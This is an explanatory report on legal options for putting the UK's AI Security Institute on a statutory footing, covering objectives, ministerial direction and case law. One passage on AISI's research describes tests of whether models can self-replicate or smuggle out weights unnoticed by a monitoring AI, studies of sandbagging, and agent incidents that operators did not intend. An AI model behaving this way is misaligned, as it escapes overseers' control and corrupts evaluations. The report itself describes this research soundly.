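# Statutory objectives and ministerial direction for a UK frontier AI body

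## The AI Security Institute and the proposals to put it in statute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the UK government that tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and studies its risks. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. No Act of Parliament created it or sets out its purpose. Since 2024, ministers, MPs, peers and campaigners have proposed founding laws, either for AISI itself or for a new body beside it. Drafters of such a law must decide which aims to include (safety, national security, innovation, economic growth) and how much control ministers keep over the body.

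### What AISI does, and on what terms

On its GOV.UK page, the AI Security Institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is best known for its evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Ministers planned tests in four areas in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology policy paper that announced the body. Testers would measure how much a model helps someone mount a cyberattack or build a chemical or biological weapon, and would try to break the model's safeguards. They would also study effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs, and look for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

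AISI also does its own research. In a recent comparison on its website, it found that two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured that gap at six to ten months.

AISI can test a closed model before its release only if the developer agrees to provide access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but note that it has no legal power to compel access and that only legislation could change this. This mattered in September 2026, when, by their account, the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access was restored after 17 days. LBC's *AI breach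 of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. It is doubtful that a British access power would have produced the models any sooner, because the American companies would have faced a UK legal duty that conflicted with a request from their own government. But it would at least have given them a legal reason to refuse that request.

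AISI's other limits are deliberate. The 2023 paper stated that AISI would not be a regulator, determine government regulation, certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot order the developer to fix it or delay a release.

AISI has "over a hundred" technical experts, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, via WSOC-TV, 30 November 2026) put the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. AISI may get more money from the latest Budget, which put another £500 million into a package that covers frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection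 of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Downing Street did not say how much of that goes to AISI.

### A division of a department

AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. It was previously a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Because it is a division of a department, it has no separate legal personality and cannot own property, sign a contract or go to court in its own name. Its staff are civil servants, and under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 Court of Appeal case, the law generally treats a decision that an official takes on a minister's behalf as the minister's own.

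Ministers can change AISI's purpose by announcing a new one. Its first mission was to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI. The wording about equipping governments came later, and neither House voted on either version. The 2023 paper was a command paper, which ministers lay before Parliament for its information. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave AISI its present name and removed bias from its agenda in an announcement timed for a conference in Munich. In autumn 2026 ministers gave it a leading role in drafting international technical standards, which was not among its three original functions (evaluation, safety research and the exchange of information).

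Parliament has some power here because it approves the department's funding, its committees can call ministers and officials to give evidence, and any member can table a question. The Civil Service Code also offers some protection. It requires officials to be honest and objective, so a minister who disliked a test result could not properly ask them to alter it. But the Code leaves the minister free to decide which risks officials study and, for the most part, what they publish. AISI published its November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister about the pace of AI development because he asked it to.

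### Promises of legislation, 2024 to 2026

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said the planned bill would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body that a minister sponsors but does not run from day to day. The government was still committed to both ideas in January 2025, when it answered a report from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation, promised to consult shortly, and said they would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

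Six months later, ministers' answers no longer mentioned the commitment. An MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. In her reply of 18 July 2025, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces, the minister Feryal Clark did not say whether it did. She said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, such as in a hospital or a bank. A question in the Lords, which Parallel Parliament records under the same title, asked whether AISI's advisory role would grow to include binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer on 28 October 2025, and added that the government wanted the UK to be ready for the changes AI would bring.

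The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's bills for the parliamentary session, contained no AI bill. Peers raised the omission on 4 June. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Holmes suggested a bill covering AI across all sectors, and another peer, who had served on the committee for the Communications Act 2003, wanted a committee of both Houses to take evidence on the proposals first.

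Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and reorganised Whitehall within weeks. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported on 21 July that he was merging the science department with the Department for Business and Trade. The merger created the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office instead, and Narayan received a seat in the Cabinet. Because AISI had no statutory functions, it could move to a new department with new ministers without Parliament amending any Act. A body with its own statute would have kept its functions and objectives through the reorganisation, whichever minister became responsible for it.

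Narayan was at first unenthusiastic about legislation. At the Labour conference in September he argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, put the claim about copyright to John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS. Buyers thought it overstated the law, which exposes developers who train on unlicensed material to civil claims from the owners but does not ban development. He could identify rules for particular sectors, such as medical devices and financial services, and general emergency legislation, but no UK law aimed specifically at frontier models.

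On 12 October, however, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He had in mind an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. It tightens cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) commits the government to explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight, and to look at how organisations might report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that this amounted to no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on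 AI developers. The government's release supports her reading, since it commits only to exploring and looking at changes. She also noted that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, the likely victims of an AI-enabled attack, and not to AI companies.

In a letter to Prime Minister Burnham dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain. Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a further passage, in which the institute saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the Commons select committees, on 30 November. He announced a Cabinet committee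 on AI, which he will chair, and four principles that he wants the G20 countries to adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. One is that independent experts can check how developers manage their risks.

His domestic announcements were narrower. The government will amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. Burnham *asked* AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Downing Street's account of the session does not mention a statute for AISI or a frontier AI bill. Neither does The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, which rounds up commentary from the following days and looks ahead mainly to the G20 summit of November 2027. At the start of December 2026, AISI still had no founding statute and the government had not announced a bill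 to provide one.

### What a founding statute would contain

An Act setting up a frontier AI body would normally begin by making it a legal person (a "body corporate") with a board, staff and a source of money. It would then list the body's functions, which are the tasks the statute gives it, such as testing frontier models or publishing research on them. A statutory body may do only what its Act authorises and whatever is incidental to that. If the list were narrow, a statutory AISI might have to wait for Parliament before taking up a new subject, which AISI can now do as soon as a minister agrees.

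Powers are the legal means by which a body carries out its functions, especially when someone refuses to cooperate. A power to require developers to hand over a model, or to answer questions about how they trained it, would fill the gap that the White House episode exposed.

An objective is an end that a statute tells a body to pursue when it performs its functions. If a body's function is to test frontier AI models, an objective of protecting the public from serious harm guides its choice of which models to test and what to look for. An Act can rank a body's objectives as primary and secondary. The body must advance a secondary objective only so far as its primary objectives allow, so a body with safety as its primary objective and growth as its secondary one could promote growth only in ways compatible with safety.

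A duty is something the body must do, such as sending Parliament a yearly report. A duty to have regard is weaker. It requires the body to consider a matter properly before deciding, but not to achieve a particular result. For example, the growth duty in section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires the regulators it covers to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth.

The Act would also reserve some powers to ministers. Ministers usually appoint the chair and influence the budget, and they may have formal ways to shape the body's work. The strongest is a direction, a binding instruction given under a statutory power. A weaker one is a strategic steer, a minister's published statement of what a public body should prioritise, which may or may not have a statutory basis. This report calls a steer a statement of strategic priorities if it is made under statute, after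 consultation and a parliamentary procedure, and the regulator must have regard to it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, works under one. Operational independence means freedom from ministerial instruction in individual cases, within aims set by Parliament or ministers. An Act can give a body much of this independence and still let ministers set its general course.

### An evaluator or a regulator

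"Putting AISI on a statutory footing" can mean establishing it in law as either an evaluator or a regulator. An evaluator tests models and reports what it finds but has no power to restrict them, while a regulator can impose and enforce legal requirements on developers. AISI is an evaluator, and the plan of January 2025 would have kept it one. Binding rules would have applied to companies, while the statute for AISI would have supported voluntary cooperation. The Lords question of October 2025 was about turning AISI into a regulator. A Commons committee that called for legislation in November 2026 wanted separate bodies for the two roles. According to the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wanted AISI to supply technical evidence and a regulator to have the power to pause training or prohibit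 a model's deployment.

A legal right of access makes it harder to distinguish an evaluator from a regulator. Testing a model does not restrict it, so a right to test fits the definition of an evaluator. But the right has little effect if developers can refuse without penalty, and whoever penalises a refusal is enforcing a legal requirement. Parliament could give the job of enforcement to the courts or a separate regulator instead of the evaluator.

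The distinction matters for objectives because regulators and evaluators make different kinds of decision. A regulator that delays a model's release harms the developer and everyone who would have used the model, so it needs some instruction from Parliament about how to weigh that harm against the danger. An evaluator mostly produces findings, and economic growth has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Growth could still affect how an evaluator spends its time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of private firms that test and verify AI systems. They accept that this would go beyond its present remit and need a deliberate political decision. A minister could currently make that decision alone, but under a statute it would depend on the functions and objectives that Parliament had chosen.

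Secrecy also makes the two bodies harder to combine. The 2023 paper argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. An evaluator can do its job while keeping that knowledge inside government, but a regulator that prohibits a product generally has to give the company reasons and defend them in court. The 2023 paper also expressed the hope that AISI would act as a trusted intermediary for information that developers do not share with one another, and a developer may well tell less to a body that can use the information to fine it. Parliament could put both jobs in one organisation, but the Act would have to specify whether the testers may pass what they learn to the enforcers.

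## How a statutory objective binds a public body

No Act can settle every choice a public body will face. A frontier AI body's Act would probably leave it to decide how long to spend on each model and whom to tell about the results. An objective limits that discretion but does not add to the body's powers. For example, section 1 of the Food Standards Act 1999 gives the Food Standards Agency a main objective "in carrying out its functions", so the objective governs how the Agency carries out tasks it already has.

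### Using a power for the purposes of the Act

Courts enforce objectives through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it chose well. The leading case concerned milk prices. In the 1960s farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to a Milk Marketing Board, which paid a different price in each of eleven regions. South-eastern farmers received 1.19 pence a gallon more than those in the far west, but thought the gap should be about three and a half pence because their milk cost much less to transport. They could not win a vote on the board because most of its members represented regions that would lose money. The Agricultural Marketing Act 1958 allowed the minister to refer complaints to a committee of investigation. He refused to refer this one, and an official told the farmers that the minister's discretion was "unfettered".

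In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected that view. Lord Reid reasoned that Parliament must have given the minister the discretion so that he would use it to "promote the policy and objects of the Act". Judges decide what the policy and objects are by reading the Act as a whole. This Act compelled farmers to sell through a board that a majority could use against a minority, and the committee was there to protect the minority. It could not do so if the minister kept a genuine and substantial complaint from reaching it.

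If a public body uses a power for a purpose outside its Act, a court can quash (set aside) the decision, and the body has to decide again. The rule applies beyond ministers, and Dobson's *Threads of Steel* counts it among the modern canons of public law for all local and public authorities.

People can still disagree about what an Act is for. In 2016 a minister issued guidance to the authorities that run the local government pension scheme, under a power to guide its "administration and management". The minister told them not to use pension policies for boycotts of foreign nations or UK defence industries, or to pursue policies contrary to UK foreign or defence policy. In *R (Palestine Solidarity Campaign Ltd) v Secretary of State for Housing* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the minister had exceeded his powers. Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, found that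 Parliament had let the minister guide how the authorities approached investment decisions, but that the minister had used the power to enforce foreign and defence policy. The two dissenting judges thought the Act's purposes extended to the public interest, including the risk that boycotts would undermine foreign policy.

A minister with a statutory power to guide a frontier AI body might likewise use it to smooth a trade negotiation. Whether that was lawful would depend on the body's purpose under the Act, and an express objective would leave less room for dispute than a list of functions alone. Nobody could have challenged Kyle in court on this ground when he dropped bias from AISI's agenda, because there was no Act whose purpose he could have defeated.

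### Why courts rarely redo the weighing

The farmers' victory was limited. Lord Reid accepted that the minister could read the committee's report, decide that other public interests outweighed justice to the complainants, and do nothing. The minister would then have to answer to Parliament, but a court could not interfere.

In *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), a challenge to a programme of post office closures, the High Court similarly said that when considerations conflict, the public authority decides how much weight to give each one. A court steps in only if the authority's assessment is unreasonable or irrational, not merely because the judge would have weighed the considerations differently.

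One reason is that Parliament gave the choice to the body, not the courts. Another is that judges are badly placed to settle technical disputes. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), a case about police use of facial recognition software, a computer science professor and a witness from the software company disagreed about whether anyone could rule out bias in the software. The Court of Appeal declined to choose between them because that was not its role in a judicial review. It would presumably do the same if two experts disagreed about how dangerous a frontier model was.

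A claimant who argues that a body gave safety too little weight will usually lose. The claimant has a better chance by showing that the body pursued an aim outside its Act, or that it never considered something the Act required it to consider.

### The scale of wording

Statutes use a range of phrases to attach a body to an aim, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The strongest kind of statutory duty is a duty to secure a result, which drafters write as "must secure" or, in older Acts, "shall secure". Under the Housing Act 1996, councils must secure accommodation for certain homeless people. Croydon council did not do so in one case and blamed its finances. Field Court Chambers' *Supreme Court finds funding pressures don’t excuse local authority failure to comply* (2023) reports that the judges unanimously refused to accept general funding pressure as an excuse. They accepted, however,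 that a court should consider the council's resources when choosing between ordering the council to act and granting a milder remedy.

A duty to "secure" a result is strong, so it suits results that the body controls. Parliament could sensibly require a frontier AI body to secure that ministers receive every serious finding within a week. An evaluator has no means of ensuring that no model causes serious harm, so a duty to secure that result would not be sensible. The surrounding words can also weaken the duty. If two of Ofcom's general duties conflict, it "must secure" that the conflict is resolved "in the manner they think best", which lets Ofcom choose the result.

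The next kind of duty is to pursue an aim with reasonable effort. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, must "so far as is reasonably possible, act in a way which advances" its general objective. It has to direct its work at that objective and needs a good explanation for passing over a reasonable step that would have advanced it, but a bank's collapse would not by itself put it in breach. Some Acts soften this duty by making the body's own opinion the test. The former postal regulator had to choose the approach that, in its own opinion, would do most for the users of postal services. A claimant had to show that the regulator did not really think its approach was best for those users, or could not reasonably have thought so.

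A secondary objective, such as the financial regulators' growth and competitiveness objective, also requires a body to act on it, not just consider it. If two options serve the primary objective equally well, the body should choose the one that advances the secondary objective.

The duty to have regard is weaker, and its strength varies. Ofcom must have regard to certain principles of good regulation "in all cases", but to a longer list of matters only where they "appear to them to be relevant".

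The weakest wording is a permission, such as "may take into account", which leaves the body free to ignore the matter altogether. It is still useful, because without it someone might argue that the matter fell outside the purposes of the Act and that the body should not have considered it. Permission can also be conditional. In the 2020 pensions case, according to the summary in *Palestine Solidarity and Another v Secretary of State for Housing*, Lord Carnwath said that pension trustees "may take non-financial considerations into account" if this poses no significant risk of financial loss to the scheme and they have good reason to think its members would agree. Parliament could similarly permit an AI body to consider a developer's commercial interests if doing so posed no significant risk to the public.

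### What having regard involves

Most case law on duties to "have regard" comes from equality legislation. The public sector equality duty, now in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equal opportunity. The post office case arose under an earlier version of the duty that dealt with disability. The government had proposed closing up to 2,500 post offices. Judy Brown, who was disabled and had no car, used the one in the old town of Hastings twice a week for herself and her 86-year-old mother. She argued that ministers had not properly considered people like her.

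The High Court held that a duty to have due regard to a goal requires an authority to give the goal appropriate regard in the circumstances, not to achieve it. The authority may weigh economic and practical factors against the goal. The judges refused to read into the Act a requirement for a formal impact assessment. But the people taking the decision must know that the duty exists and consider it before and while they decide, because an authority cannot justify its decision afterwards by reference to a duty that nobody had in mind. They must approach it "in substance, with rigour and with an open mind". The duty continues over time. An authority that keeps no record of its thinking will find it harder to persuade a court that it considered the duty. The authority also cannot delegate the duty. If a frontier AI body hired private firms to run its tests, it would have to choose firms able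 and willing to give proper regard to the goal, and then supervise them.

The Court of Appeal applied similar principles in *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013), after a minister decided to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people to live in their own homes. A court considers what the minister herself knew and took into account, and will not assume that she knew whatever her officials knew. Officials must be rigorous in their enquiries and not merely tell a minister what she wants to hear. According to Legal Action Group's *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the decision was unlawful because nobody had drawn the minister's attention to the possible harm to disabled people or to her legal duties. The government then took the decision again, this time considering the duty, and the fund closed in 2015.

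Two other cases show how much consideration is enough. Birmingham council decided to save money by providing social care only for people with "critical" needs and no longer meeting "substantial" ones. Legal Action Group's *R (W) v Birmingham CC* records that the council lost because its papers discussed the likely impact in general terms and never assessed how the change would affect people in practice. In Legal Action Group's *R (MA) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, by contrast, the government won. Its "bedroom tax" cut housing benefit for tenants with more bedrooms than the rules allowed, which plainly put some disabled people at risk. The minister had understood that risk and his legal duties, and had weighed them against the budget, so the Court of Appeal found that he had met the duty even though the risk to disabled tenants remained.

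The facial recognition case is the most relevant to an AI body because it shows that having regard can require a body to gather information. South Wales Police had never checked whether their software was less accurate for women or for people from ethnic minorities. They relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, in which he had seen no bias. The Court of Appeal found this inadequate because he did not know who had passed the cameras without setting off an alert, as the system deleted their data almost at once to protect privacy. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court called this understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty. The police also could not rely on the fact that officers reviewed each match before acting on it, or that the system was only being trialled.

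The equality duty requires a public body only to take reasonable steps to learn what it does not yet know. The court declared only that the police had breached this duty, along with privacy and data protection law. It hoped that forces would check such software in future, but did not forbid them to use it.

It is uncertain how far this applies to duties on other subjects. Many Acts, including the one that contains the growth duty, say "have regard" without "due". The difference may be slight, since the High Court treated "due" as meaning "proper". But the judges in the equality cases stressed how much anti-discrimination law depends on the equality duties, and a court might require less of a body that must have regard to economic growth. If it required the same, a team of AI testers might need some evidence about investment and jobs before it could lawfully decide when to publish.

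When a public body must have regard to a document, such as a code of practice, it may depart from it only for convincing reasons. In the post office case, the High Court required "cogent reasons" for departing from a statutory code on disability, but added that the code could not create new legal duties. This is the closest guidance in the case law on how firmly a minister's statement of priorities would constrain a body that must have regard to it.

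### Ranked and unranked lists

Most regulators have several aims, so it matters a good deal whether their Acts rank them. Ofcom's general duties, in section 3 of the Communications Act 2003, are partly ranked. Its principal duty is to further the interests of citizens in communications matters and of consumers in the relevant markets. Under that duty, it must secure seven things, including the best use of the radio spectrum and adequate protection from harmful online content. It must also have regard to the principles of good regulation and, where they seem relevant, to fifteen further matters, including investment and innovation, the vulnerability of children and the prevention of crime. Another six matters apply to online safety.

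The section settles a few conflicts in advance. If Ofcom's general duties conflict with its duty to secure a universal postal service, the postal duty takes priority. The Act also normally requires Ofcom to have regard to the desirability of self-regulation, but not when it carries out its online safety functions. An Act for a frontier AI body could similarly require the body to consider growth when it awards research grants, for example, but not when it carries out testing.

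Ofcom resolves the remaining conflicts between its general duties as it thinks best. A court would struggle to fault the result, but if Ofcom resolves a conflict between citizens and consumers in an important case, it must publish a statement of what the conflict was, how it resolved it and why. Its annual report must also summarise how it resolved important conflicts among all its general duties.

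The Food Standards Act is much shorter. It gives the Food Standards Agency one main objective, to protect public health from risks connected with food "and otherwise to protect the interests of consumers in relation to food". Public health comes first because ministers set up the Agency in 2000 after BSE ("mad cow disease") and other outbreaks.

Carr (2026) argues in *The Regulating For Growth Bill* that each new duty gives a public body a little more freedom to depart from what Parliament intended. Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for a bill to reform regulators, writes that officials at the Department for Business and Trade once tried to count the duties on Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, and gave up at 400. Former chief executives of Ofwat and Ofgem, the water and energy regulators, told him they had so many duties that they could do more or less what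 they wanted, since some duty would always justify it. Carr therefore wants Parliament to remove duties, and doubts that strengthening the growth duty, which applies on top of all the others, would change many decisions.

His evidence is thin, consisting of an unfinished count and remarks from two unnamed people, but Natural England's own account is consistent with what he says. According to a transcript published by the UK Parliament, Tony Juniper told a Commons committee that a 2006 Act gave Natural England the purpose of conserving and enhancing the natural environment, and that its work rests on "literally hundreds of statutory duties and powers". When Parliament does not rank a body's duties, the body or its minister will. Natural England has aligned its duties and powers behind its own strategy, "Recovering Nature for Growth, Health and Security". In March 2026, ministers announced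 new strategic policy statements to give Natural England and the Environment Agency a clear direction, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sustainable Development for Nature and Growth* (2026).

Some evidence points the other way. The National Audit Office's *Environmental regulation reform requires strategic approach* lists legislation among the constraints on Natural England. Carr himself says that most regulators he knows could not do more for growth unless Parliament changed their other duties or gave them more money, which suggests that they cannot do whatever they want. The evidence probably conflicts because duties differ in strength. A body with many duties to have regard to something can cite any of them as a reason for its decision, but it has little discretion if it must secure many particular results.

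A new AI body would begin with fewer duties than Natural England, but equality, data protection and human rights law would apply to it from the first day. Lists of duties also tend to grow. Parliament has amended section 3 repeatedly since 2003 to add network security, online harms and other matters.

The obvious reply to Carr is that a single objective hides trade-offs without removing them. Banning a cheap food with a small health risk would protect public health but leave shoppers with higher prices and less choice. Health, price and choice all fall within the Food Standards Agency's "main objective", and the Act does not specify how to balance them. The Agency's own brochure refers to its "main objectives", in the plural. British Progress's *England has too many environmental regulators and no one in charge* proposes merging several environmental bodies into one, but the purpose it suggests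 for the new regulator still includes reconciling competing demands on land and sea.

An AI body whose only objective was "safety" would still have to divide its testers between cyberattacks and biological weapons, and decide whether publishing a weakness helped defenders more than attackers. Ofcom must publish reasons for its most important choices between citizens and consumers, whereas a body with one broad objective might make equally difficult choices without acknowledging them. Carr's argument still holds in a narrower form, because a short objective does rule out some reasons for a decision. For example, a food agency could not cite its Act to defend approving a dangerous additive to help an exporter.

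### One finding under four drafts

Suppose a statutory evaluator tests a new frontier model and finds that it materially helps people carry out cyberattacks. The developer plans to announce a large investment in Britain in ten days, and bad publicity might deter it. The Act lets the evaluator choose to whom, when and in how much detail it reports its findings. No other growth duty applies.

| Draft of the Act | The body must | The body may | The body may not |
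|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is the only objective | Decide on the basis of what protects the public | Delay or shorten the report for a safety reason | Delay it to protect the investment |
| Safety is the objective, with a duty to have regard to growth | Properly consider the effect on the investment before it decides | Publish at once anyway, or adjust the timing if the public stays protected | Ignore the investment, or let it defeat the safety objective |
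| Safety is the primary objective and growth the secondary one | Protect the public first, then choose the option that is better for growth among those that are equally safe | Publish at once if waiting would leave people less safe | Trade safety for investment, or disregard growth when safety leaves room for it |
| Safety, security, innovation and growth are unranked | Consider every aim and decide between them | Publish at once, or wait until after the announcement | Leave out an aim, or strike an irrational balance |

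None of the drafts allows the body to falsify the result, because a function of reporting findings does not include reporting something the testers did not find.

Under the first draft, the body could hold back technical details while the developer fixed the problem, because attackers might learn the method from early publication. But a commercial reason can often be presented as a safety reason. If the body depends on developers for access to their models, it could argue that if it embarrassed this developer, it would lose the chance to test the next model, leaving the public less safe. That reason is lawful if the decision-makers really hold it. A court would look at the records made at the time, and emails that discussed only the investment would damage the body's case.

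The limit of what the evaluator may lawfully do is least certain under the second draft. Suppose it privately warned the developer, ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, then published ten days later. If the organisations most exposed to attack had received the warning they needed, a court would probably accept that the evaluator had pursued safety and taken growth into account. If hospitals had spent those ten days unaware of a risk they could have reduced, the delay would look like a decision to sacrifice the objective. Between those cases, the evaluator would decide how much weight to give each consideration, and a judge would be slow to intervene.

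A secondary objective does more for growth than a duty to have regard to it, and may also protect safety better. Under the second draft, an evaluator that found two equally safe ways to report could consider the effect on investment and then choose either. Under the third, it would need a reason to choose the one that did more economic damage. But the third draft also expressly puts safety ahead of growth, so a body that accepted a real loss of safety would find that much harder to defend.

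If the aims were unranked, the evaluator could wait the full ten days and say openly that it did so for the investment, or publish on the first day and accept losing the investment. Either decision would probably be lawful if it had weighed the aims seriously. Suppressing the finding permanently would be harder to defend, since it would leave the safety aim with almost no effect. A duty to publish reasons, like Ofcom's, would eventually make the choice public, though perhaps not while secrecy rules still covered the finding.

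Parliament could avoid much of this by removing the discretion. If the Act required the body to report every serious cyber finding to the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours, the body would send the same report on the same day under all four drafts, and the objectives would affect only what it did next.

The courts would rarely decide such a case in time. Outsiders might never learn that the body had delayed, and ten days would usually pass before a full hearing. In the post office case, ministers argued that the court should refuse any remedy, partly because the closures had already happened. The wording would matter earlier, when the body's lawyers advised on the decision or a minister's office rang to ask whether the report could wait until after the announcement. Under the first draft, the chief executive could answer that the law did not allow a delay for that reason. Under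 the fourth, she could not say that and would have to refuse on her own judgement or agree.

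## Safety or national security as the main objective

An Act that makes safety the main objective must define what safety covers, and since February 2025 ministers have preferred the word "security". For frontier AI the two overlap a good deal, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers both the public and the state. But each would bring some different risks within the body's remit, and they differ in how much influence they give ministers.

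### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle's renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is the closest thing to a test of "safety" against "security" as an objective. Ten days after announcing the change in Munich, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that the new name better reflected AISI's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

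Kyle also changed AISI's instructions. He set up a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, and told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He emphasised its work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research arm) and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would address through other programmes.

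Ministers presented this as continuity. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that AISI's work "won't change". In his written statement to Parliament of 24 February, he described security risks as the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". This was not quite right, because the department's 2023 founding paper for AISI included plans to test for biased outputs, systemic discrimination and privacy harms, and put "both AI safety and security" in scope. But the same paper also covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so Kyle's claim had some basis for the gravest risks. His letter kept loss of control, citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from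 the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the use of frontier AI in defence, because such models have cyber vulnerabilities and can leak sensitive training data. She worried less about the word "security" than about "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in its name clearing these models for use too early. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The press release gave her some grounds for this, because it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to explore using the company's AI in public services. A safety objective would not have prevented that conflict of interest either.

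### AISI's research before and after

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its new priorities in *Our Research Agenda*, which lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can serve good or harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI had added criminal misuse and dropped bias, as Kyle had instructed.

AISI's agenda was broader than its new name suggests. Its work on societal resilience, which it described as a new activity for 2025, covers people's overreliance on AI, disruption to the labour market and the instability that many interacting AI agents could cause in financial markets. In its research on human influence, AISI studies whether users who form emotional bonds with chatbots become easier to manipulate. That research is hard to classify as national security, but AISI can do it because no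 statute confines it to that purpose.

Loss-of-control research also survived, and has probably become more prominent. By May 2025 AISI had built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model had to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing legitimate work, without another AI system noticing. AISI also planned to study "sandbagging", when a model deliberately performs badly in a test to hide what it can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss-of-control risks and another on societal impacts. In September 2026 Narayan told the Commons about a series of incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself, in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

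The episode is limited evidence about the effect of the words "safety" and "security". Kyle changed the name and the instructions together, and the instructions are enough to explain why bias disappeared from AISI's agenda. No court had to decide whether a project fell within "security". If Parliament put either word in an Act, AISI's lawyers would have to ask whether each new line of research fell within it.

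### What national security means in law

UK statutes often refer to national security but generally do not define it. The leading case on its meaning is *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman (AP)* (2001). The Home Secretary wanted to deport Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion who worked in Oldham, because the Security Service believed that he supported an Islamist group fighting in Kashmir. The Service thought him unlikely to carry out violence in Britain. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a specialist tribunal, ruled that a person offended against national security only by supporting violence "targeted at" the UK, its system of government or its people. This included violence against a foreign government that was likely to retaliate against the UK.

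The House of Lords rejected that definition as too narrow. Lord Slynn held that the threat could be indirect, so long as there was a "real possibility" of harm to the UK. He also accepted that cooperating with other states against terrorism could promote British security. Lord Hoffmann thought the phrase plainly meant "the security of the United Kingdom and its people". In his view, judges could decide what the phrase meant, but whether a particular step was in the interests of national security was a policy question for ministers.

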